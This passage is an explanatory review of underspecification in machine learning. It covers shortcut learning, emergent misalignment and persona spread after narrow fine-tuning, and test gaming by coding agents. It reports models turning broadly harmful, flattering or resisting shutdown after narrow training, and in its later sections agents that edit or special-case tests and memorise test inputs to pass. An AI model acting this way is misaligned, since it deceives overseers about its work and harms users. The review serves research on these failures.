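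In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), Li, Gai and Zhang report the same order for coloured handwritten digits. The network learned colour first, and the digit's shape became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the colour shortcut, while training on smaller batches weakened it. So which feature a network relies on also depends on settings that a developer may have picked for convenience.

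### The same correlation in a small and a large dataset

If the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs, a set of ten contains one exception on average, and a set of 10,000 contains about a thousand. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the effect of this difference by treating learning as compression. For a dataset of *N* examples, the cost of a rule is:

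total cost = *L* + *N* × *e*

*L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and *e* is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. The theory predicts that a network learns the rule that needs the fewest bits in total.

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and the animal rule takes 1,000, and the animal rule makes no mistakes. If the background rule is right 90% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example. The animal rule then gives the shorter total description once *N* exceeds 900/0.47, or about 1,900 examples. If the background rule is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 11,000 examples.

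Marty and colleagues tested the theory with coloured digits, training networks on datasets of different sizes. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. Across different versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976, though the switch was gradual. Marty and colleagues estimate *L* from how quickly a network learns each feature on its own, which helps the predictions match the results. The result therefore supports a link between feature choice and ease of learning more than a link between feature choice and simplicity defined independently of learning.

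More data can also increase reliance on spurious features. Some of the images carried a watermark, drawn from a large set of patterns, that predicted the label well but only in the training environments. With enough data, it became worthwhile to learn all these patterns, and the networks used them instead of shape. Bayat and colleagues prove that a linear model can keep relying on the background however large the dataset grows, if each example has enough unique details for the model to memorise the exceptions.

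A handful of examples is almost always at the small end of this range, where the network learns the easier feature. But which feature is easier depends on earlier training. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, so a pretrained network may need far fewer examples to learn the intended feature.

### Equal scores, different rules

The current use of "underspecification" in machine learning goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that weren't used in training. They found that repeated runs of the same procedure gave models with different defects, even when the runs differed only in the random seed,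 which determines things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. If a spurious feature simply improved accuracy, every run would be expected to have the same defect.

A simulated epidemic shows how this can happen. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and *D* is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts. In the standard model, however, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts searching.

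D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. They then compared how similar each model rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". Across occupations, the correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the actual share of women ranged from 0.3 to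 0.7, depending on the model.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Held-out accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A model that predicts that the second sentence follows whenever both contain the same words would score 0% on these pairs.

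A network can also switch rules during a single training run. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes networks that learned grammar from sentences compatible with two rules. In some runs, accuracy on sentences where the rules gave different answers rose and fell throughout training, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed stable. A developer who stopped such a run a little earlier or later could get a network that follows a different rule.

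Larger language models may vary less across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds drifted apart during training, and that only in the larger models did they slowly come back together. But the study averages its measure over all the words in a text, so two models could get similar predictions on average and still disagree on rare disambiguating cases.

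Held-out accuracy has the same weakness, which a simple bound makes precise. For any two rules *h₁* and *h₂*:

|accuracy of *h₁* − accuracy of *h₂*| ≤ share of held-out cases where *h₁* and *h₂* differ

For the classifiers trained on red circles and blue squares, the share of disambiguating cases was zero. If it is 1%, a model that gets all of those cases wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. In a test of 1,000 cases, that is about the size of the sampling error for a model that scores 90%. Collecting more held-out data from the same source reduces the sampling error but doesn't widen the gap. The developer has to score the disambiguating cases separately, which requires knowing or guessing the rival rule.

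### Whether early training fixes the rule

Since networks pick up easy features first, it might help to make a spurious feature unreliable at the beginning of training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this by laying a texture over photographs of ten kinds of object. In the first stage of training, the texture matched the object's class in a set share of images (10% would be chance). In the second stage, the texture strongly predicted the class. In the test images, the texture belonged to a different class from the object. The table shows how often the networks' answers followed the object and how often they followed the texture, averaged over two types of network.

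| Texture matched in first stage | Before second stage: object / texture | After 1 pass through the second-stage data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% / 7% | 5% / 83% | 0% / 100% |
| 50% | 15% / 56% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 100% |
| 75% | 9% / 75% | 0% / 99% | 0% / 100% |
| 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

When the texture was unreliable in the first stage, the networks relied on it less, but a single pass through the new data undid most of the benefit. Degrading the images in the first stage didn't help if the texture still predicted the label.

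The benefit lasted better with handwritten digits. After one pass through the second-stage data, one small network still identified 95% of conflicting digits by shape if the texture had matched in 25% of the first-stage images, compared with 48% if it had always matched. This may be because digits are easy. A network that already recognises them well has a low loss, so using the texture would reduce it only slightly. The networks in the photograph experiment recognised less than a third of the objects, so their loss was high and using the texture could reduce it quickly. If this is right, early training protects the intended rule only when the network has learned that rule well. Park and colleagues didn't test the reverse order, in which a network learns the shortcut first and then sees data that contradict it.

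Another experiment kept the image features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. As the training textures went from matching the digit only by chance to always matching it, accuracy on digits with a matching texture rose from 62% to 99%, while accuracy on digits with a conflicting texture fell from 59% to 0.5%. Choosing between these classifiers by held-out accuracy would have selected the one that did worst on conflicting digits.

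### A tag that triggered web searches

Shortcuts can also affect the steps an AI agent takes to reach an answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use web search and a Python interpreter. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Here the reward depended only on the final answer. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python.

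In each experiment, Yang and colleagues added a cue, such as a tag containing "WEB_INDEX_742", to all the factual questions. "Search for factual questions" and "search when the cue is present" then fit the training set equally well. To distinguish between the two rules, they gave the trained model maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the rate of search calls on two sets of maths problems.

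| Cue added to the factual questions | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| Request to put the answer between tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| "Reference" tag | +7.7 | +20.1 |

On GSM8K, the web index tag raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The model could ignore a useless search and still answer correctly, so the reward did little to discourage searching. When Yang and colleagues had another model judge each tool call and penalized unnecessary ones, the effect of the cues almost disappeared.

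No such shortcut formed when Yang and colleagues instead put code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, on the maths problems. These cues hardly changed how often the model used Python on factual questions. Their explanation is that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the model learns to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

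Competence alone wasn't enough, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. The web index tag doesn't indicate whether a question needs a search, but the model had probably seen similar text near search results in its earlier training, which would make the link easier to learn. The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. When the cue was a request for answer tags, the effect on DeepMath was 11.7 points if 80% of the cued training examples were paired with search, and zero if 70% were.

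The competence explanation is plausible, but it rests on one task that the model learned and one that it didn't, and the two tasks also differ in subject and tool. Yang and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed. McCoy and colleagues found that results varied across 100 runs of BERT, so repeated runs are needed to confirm the exact sizes of these effects and the apparent threshold between 70% and 80%.

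## How far a small fine-tuning set reaches

Fine-tuning examples can leave open how widely a rule applies, as well as which feature it depends on. Suppose every example shows a model giving reckless medical advice. The rules "give reckless advice about medicine" and "answer as a reckless adviser would" both fit all the examples, but only the second also calls for reckless advice about investments. Researchers use "persona" to mean the character that a model's answers fit, such as a reckless adviser or a helpful assistant.

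### Outdated names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. Its answers then matched a nineteenth-century persona, even on inputs unrelated to birds, as Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues recount in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. The rule "use old names for birds" would also have fit the training data.

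Betley and colleagues explain the result using the two factors in Bayes' rule, prior and likelihood. The broad rule plausibly has the higher prior, because a pretrained model has seen a great deal of nineteenth-century writing and very little by modern people who are old-fashioned only about birds. The likelihood may also favour the broad rule, since a modern speaker who prefers old names might sometimes use a current one. If a nineteenth-century speaker is just 10% more likely than a modern one to give each name in the data, 100 names shift the odds towards the broad rule by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000.

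A person might notice that every prompt is about birds and conclude that the lesson is about birds. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such step. It minimises this loss over *N* examples:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(answerᵢ | promptᵢ)

The loss scores each answer given its prompt and doesn't depend on how the prompts were chosen. In concept learning this is called weak sampling, and under it the size principle doesn't favour the narrow rule. A model that also changes its answers about inventions or medicine incurs no extra loss, because the data contain no prompts on those topics.

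### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of this kind, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In a control, they presented the same code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, concludes from the control that the model learned something other than the code itself, since the text was nearly identical and only the implied intent differed.

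Other narrow datasets have the same effect, including datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Even datasets that express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can have this effect.

Measured misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions asked. In most of these studies, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. The original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found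 that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so "broad" misalignment can cover several different rules.

Training data can have such effects without looking suspicious. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to find 6,575 datasets that read much like ordinary training data but raised the rate of an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Their methods produced sets of only about 150 prompts and responses. Because they searched for these effects, the count doesn't show how common they are in ordinary training data. But they do occur in practice. After deploying Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset used to train the model had made it more dishonest.

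### Why the broad rule wins

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why a model trained on bad advice in one field doesn't just learn to give bad advice in that field. Experts had failed to predict the broad result. (Predicting such effects from the data remains hard: machine-learning researchers in the study by Ye and colleagues were right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.)

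Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow rule, but only with an added penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(answer) × log (*p*(answer) / *q*(answer))

Suppose the original model answers a financial question carefully 99% of the time and recklessly 1% of the time. If training on medical advice shifts these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.46. If nothing changes, it is zero. Adding this divergence to the loss, averaged over prompts outside the narrow field, means that learning the broad rule raises the loss. In effect, the penalty replaces the missing examples that would have shown the model keeping its original behaviour on those prompts.

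Soligo and colleagues compared the two rules. The broad rule had a lower loss, meaning that it gave the bad answers in the training data a higher probability. It was also more stable. When they randomly disturbed the learned changes in the weights, the broad rule's loss rose more slowly than the narrow rule's.

One possible explanation is that the narrow rule has two parts, the bad advice and the condition that triggers it. If pretraining has already given the model a general representation of reckless speakers, learning the broad rule only requires strengthening that representation, while learning the narrow rule also requires tying it to one subject. This resembles the description-length argument about coloured digits, in which a model trained on little data learns the rule with the shorter description.

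There isn't yet good evidence that broad rules win because they are simple in some measurable sense. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether several standard complexity measures, based on a network's internal activity and gradients, predicted which model checkpoints would follow the deeper of two patterns in a prompt. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but they had picked the best layer for each measure, and random numbers reached 0.4 with the same selection. Checkpoints that generalised well could score as either simple or complex. These tests used arithmetic and text classification, so they don't directly contradict Soligo and colleagues, whose comparison rests on loss and stability.

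### When the examples are only in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can also produce emergent misalignment, without changing the weights. Afonin and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. When they told models to prioritize the context, misaligned answers became more common.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished between several things that "following the context" could mean. They put eight pieces of harmful advice in a prompt, then asked 64 broad questions. The same advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers in one version and as documents to consult in the other. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice for each of two subjects.

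Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often with the demonstrations than with the documents, by 30 percentage points when the advice was about finance and 32 points when it was about sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap barely shrank when Liu and colleagues dropped every question close to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. On the remaining 35 questions, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time with financial demonstrations and 1.1% of the time with documents.

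Model families differed greatly. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points for financial advice, while several other leading and open models had none. Eight examples can therefore be enough to specify a broadly bad character for one model but not for another.

In further variations, the effect depended heavily on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. Question-and-answer pairs had no effect when they were labelled as negative examples or other people's cases. A log of assistant responses led to misaligned answers 3.9% of the time. When the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same style, the rate rose to 52.3%, and the same request raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%. Some of this increase comes from the model following instructions, since the request asks for the same attitude and decision rule as well as the same style. Demonstrations without such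 a request are better evidence that a model extends a narrow pattern without being asked to.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tried to use prompts to reproduce the odd personas that come from fine-tuning. Their main test used questions and answers containing individually harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace in Austria near the German border. They varied the number of facts, then asked Llama 3.3 70B about its name, other personal details and unrelated subjects.

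With about six facts, half of the model's answers about its identity matched Hitler, and with 15 nearly all did. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 on five unrelated questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a wider set of 38. GPT-4.1's identity answers changed almost as much, but its alignment score fell less. Facts about US presidents also had an effect, though a weaker one. With 32 facts, 40% to 60% of responses related to the president in question.

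Putting the bird names in the prompt did not reproduce the odd generalisation seen in fine-tuning. The same was true of two other datasets that had produced odd generalisations in fine-tuning, one of German cities and one of Israeli dishes. Even 90 examples in the prompt caused essentially no change of persona.

Berczi and colleagues explain the successes with the same kind of Bayesian reasoning as Betley and colleagues. A single identity accounts for many different facts, so its probability rises quickly relative to that of a separate exception for each question. They suggest that the cities, dishes and birds failed because no coherent persona lies behind them. This is hard to reconcile with the fine-tuning results, because fine-tuning on the bird names did produce a coherent nineteenth-century persona. Another possible explanation is that a list of old bird names in a prompt looks like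 a request for more of them, which gives the model no reason to answer other questions differently.

When a reader repeated the prompt experiment, Llama sometimes replied that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues agreed that the effect in prompts is largely role-play. Fine-tuning seems to change the model more deeply. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through 90 of the biographical facts, and 99% of the time after five. Berczi and colleagues then added ordinary assistant answers to the prompt, such as a statement that an AI has no body and wears no glasses. These restored 68% of the lost alignment in the model trained for two passes, but only 14% in the model trained for five.

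### The context of training

When fine-tuning, developers often give every example the same system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The learned behaviour may then stay with that prompt or spread to others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt, and its chatbot began to mention goblins outside that persona.

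Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context, with more local personas on top. If training happens in a context close to the default, it changes the shared part and the behaviour spreads. In a more distant context, the change stays local. They measure the spread like this:

narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

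To measure how close two system prompts are, they ran the untrained model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and averaged its internal activity at the last position of the input. The distance between the prompts is the cosine distance between these two averages.

Researchers fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. The further a training prompt was from the default, the narrower the learned behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

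A correlation could have other causes, so Zhao and colleagues also moved a prompt closer to the default before the main training. They used general web text to train the model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under some other prompt. Then they taught it one of the behaviours under the playful prompt. The table shows the narrowness of each behaviour in percentage points.

| First stage of training | Distance from default afterwards | Goblins | Flattery | Cheating on tests |
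|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful responses matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful responses matched to "amnesiac" | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful responses matched to "competitor" | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| "Echo" responses matched to "amnesiac" | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default made all three behaviours spread most, as the model predicts, but the size of the effect varied. Goblins still appeared mostly under the playful prompt even when its distance from the default had almost vanished. The control in the last row didn't involve the playful prompt and hardly changed its distance from the default, yet the narrowness of flattery still fell by nine points, so some of the broadening may come from the extra training itself.

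A penalty can also keep a behaviour mostly to the prompt it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without a penalty, the model mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With a KL penalty for departing from the original model's answers when there was no system prompt, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but the behaviour also became rare in many other contexts, which fits the idea of a shared default.

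This spread is narrower than emergent misalignment. A model that mentions goblins under every system prompt has learned only one behaviour, whereas the insecure-code model was trained on one behaviour and learned many. Zhao and colleagues also tested only contexts that a fixed system prompt can set up. They present distance as a way to rank training contexts, and don't claim that a developer can use it to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

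In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned a character from examples in one field and showed it in others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. Flattery and confident fabrication carried over more strongly than an "evil" character. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a persona appears inside and outside the field of training. Across five models and various training settings, the two rates lay close to a single line for each pair of fields, after a probit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. If this holds generally, changing the settings to weaken a persona outside the training field will usually weaken it inside that field too. The exception was restricting training to early layers, which sometimes made the persona spread more than training the whole network did.

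### Why a small change can't always stay local

Awasthi and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve personas. All of a network's answers depend on the same weights, so a change that corrects one answer may alter others.

In a linear model with two weights, the output is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second. To raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent adds 1 to the first weight. The output for (0, 1) doesn't change, but the output for (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6, and the output for (6, 8) rises by 6, even though this input is much further from the training example. Fine-tuning affects an input when its output depends on the weights that changed.

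For a general network, Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs. They prove that:

spillover ≥ *c* × (γ × *r* / σ)²

Here *r* is the size of the model's initial error on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the most that the model's outputs on those examples can change per unit of movement in the weights, and *c* is a constant. To remove the error, the weights have to move by at least about *r*/σ. The overlap, γ, is the smallest typical change in the other outputs per unit of movement, over all the directions in which the fine-tuning examples pull the weights. Multiplying *r*/σ by γ gives a minimum for the change in the other outputs.

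Penalizing the size of the weight change does little to limit spillover, because the formula already assumes the smallest change that works. In experiments with a small attention network, such a penalty substantially reduced the change, but large overlap still led to large spillover. The KL penalties used by Soligo and Zhao differ in that they act on the outputs, so they can push the weights in a different direction.

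The theorem assumes squared error, a small number of examples and weights that stay near their starting point. It gets weaker as the number of examples grows, because a single direction with little overlap is enough to lower γ. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear models and small networks, and say it still needs testing on language models. The formula also covers the size of the change but not its content. It would hold just as well if training on old bird names had made a model worse at French, so it can't by itself explain why the new answers fit the nineteenth century.

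### An inferred speaker or a by-product of training

In the persona explanation, bad examples are evidence about who is speaking, and the model's estimate of the speaker affects every answer. In the geometric explanation, the weight changes that serve the narrow task also affect other answers as a by-product. Nadaf aimed to distinguish between these explanations in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

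Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were the same, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, these differences lay in a small set of directions, or subspace. The four subspaces overlapped hundreds of times more than chance, so this structure was present before the model was trained on the bad examples.

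Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking this subspace in its internal activity. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activity, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

These results show that a structure linked to personas can underlie the broad behaviour. They don't show that the model learned this behaviour as something separable from the bad advice on the training subject, because blocking the subspace during fine-tuning eliminated both. The model may have been unable to learn to be reckless about anything. Blocking the subspace after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment, so the behaviour may also depend on other parts of the model once it has formed.

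Two of Nadaf's other findings are less favourable to the persona account. The strongest version of that account predicts a direction along which the persona can shift without affecting the model's performance on ordinary text, and Nadaf found none. The security-course control gave the second finding. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% harder than the same step on the educational version. But after full training, the insecure versions gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of the original order. That control is the most direct evidence that implied intent matters, so its failure in a smaller model makes the claim less secure.

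Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how far 822 ordinary user prompts that allow a harmful answer were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each model, so the link for a single prompt is probably weaker.

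They then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of getting harmful answers from an unchanged model, using a wider set of 2,000 prompts. If fine-tuning works by switching on a general persona, all three should show a similar pattern.

| Method | Average correlation with distance | Range over four models | Average harmfulness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 27.7 |
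| System prompt asking for evil answers | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 | 17.5 |

Only fine-tuning reliably had a stronger effect near its own training data. This rules out a uniform change of character, but a weaker persona account is still possible. A model could infer that the speaker is reckless and apply that inference more strongly to questions like those in its training data, much as people are more reckless about some subjects than others.

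The persona account has more trouble explaining why the format of the data matters. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in a different form, for instance turning bad medical advice into code that returns the advice, and misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average across their models and datasets. Yet a person who writes dangerous medical advice into a program seems to have no better character than one who says it aloud.

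The two studies agree that training on different kinds of bad advice leads to similar internal changes, but insecure code, the dataset that started this line of research, may work differently. Nadaf compared models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found that their internal changes pointed in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues also found high similarity between medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 is identical), but almost none between medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Blocking the insecure-code direction in a model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

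The two explanations can both be true. The overlap in the geometric account could arise because many answers draw on a shared representation of reckless speakers, which would also explain why the spillover has a recognisable character. The distances that Zhao and colleagues measure between personas are distances between patterns of internal activity, so their results fit either explanation. The breadth of the spillover isn't just the result of diffuse damage from training, because the effect of a random subspace in Nadaf's experiment was close to zero. The findings on distance and format show that it isn't a complete change of character either.

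Under both explanations, the outcome also depends on what pretraining happened to leave in the model, which can change from one week of pretraining to the next. Wen and colleagues applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to many checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining) and measured how it changed the probability of misaligned answers to general questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

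The checkpoints' scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout, so they did not predict the swings. The swings also did not seem to be noise from the latest training step, since one more step hardly changed the model's behaviour on Wen and colleagues' tests. They conjecture that the internal representations that link insecure code to a bad persona break and recover during pretraining. A related test with biographical facts in the prompt is consistent with this. From two trillion tokens onwards, a 32-billion-parameter model could name Hitler from such facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. That test has only five questions, so the size of the swings is uncertain. Still, a developer who has checked a fine-tuning set on one version of a model would have to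 check it again on the next.

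## When the examples are tests, rewards or demonstrations of a goal

A developer who wants a function *f* might specify it with two tests, *f*(2) = 4 and *f*(3) = 9. Squaring passes both, but so do 5*x* − 6 and a lookup table containing only those two entries. For the input 4, squaring returns 16, 5*x* − 6 returns 14, and the lookup table returns nothing. The tests score all three programs equally, though a synthesiser that ranks shorter programs first could still choose between them.

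If the developer wants a program that squares numbers but scores programs only by these tests, the lookup table gets a perfect score even though the developer would reject it on sight. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a test, reward or instruction in a way its author did not want.

Suppose a developer rewards a system whenever it returns the square of its input, but trains it only on the inputs 2 and 3. Every reward is correct, but a system that computes 5*x* − 6 would earn the same rewards and later return 14 instead of 16 for the input 4. Goal misgeneralization is the same problem in a system that acts. In new situations, the system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

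*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates the two failures by how the unwanted behaviour scores. The score is high in specification gaming, as when the lookup table passes both tests, and low in goal misgeneralization, because the reward was correct and returning 14 for 4 would earn nothing. This criterion needs a reward rule that covers new inputs. If the reward exists only as a list of scored cases, it doesn't determine what returning 14 would have earned, and the two failures are hard to tell apart.

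### Passing tests that no honest solution can pass

Passing a test suite doesn't show that a coding agent did the task. A false positive occurs when tests accept a wrong solution, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats gaming as a special case of this. Some false positives happen by accident because the tests cover too little. In others, the agent exploits a leak, for instance by finding the official solution online.

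Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming in *ImpossibleBench* by using tests that no honest solution could pass. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained coding problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. In one version, the model changed a single expected value, such as *f*(2) = 4 to *f*(2) = 5. In the other, it kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the official solution or an empty one passed.

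The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. Their instructions gave the written task priority and told them not to modify the tests, so any pass meant the agent had broken the specification. The table shows how often GPT-5 passed.

| Tasks | Change to the tests | Instructions | GPT-5 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One value changed | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory test added | Strict | 54% |
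| SWE-bench | Contradictory test added | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory test added | Strict, with an option to stop and call for a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | One value changed | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory test added | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory test added | Loose | 92% |

The strict instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The loosest ones were contradictory. They asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, so an agent that chose the tests arguably did half of what it was told. But GPT-5 and o3 still had rates above 85% without the words about passing all the tests, so they seem to have treated visible tests as the target without being asked to.

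Other models behaved similarly on SWE-bench with contradictory tests, with rates of 49% for o3 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. Letting the models call for a person lowered o3's rate to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised the tests or interfered with how they compared results. Making the tests read-only therefore blocked only some of the gaming. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

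These rates describe what a model does when it can't pass a test honestly, so they aren't estimates of how often it games ordinary tests. The models are also from 2025. Still, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks with honest solutions. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. Each visible test covered one feature, such as joining two tables in a database. Hidden tests combined the features, as the specification required. Their measure is:

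gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap widened with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

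Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong, because an agent that honestly tried to build a database but failed to make the parts work together would have the same gap. Weaker models did have larger gaps. The gap does measure how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality. At least one agent was unmistakably reward hacking, though. When asked for a compiler, it produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, a larger version of the lookup table for 2 and 3.

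### The agent that ran past the coin

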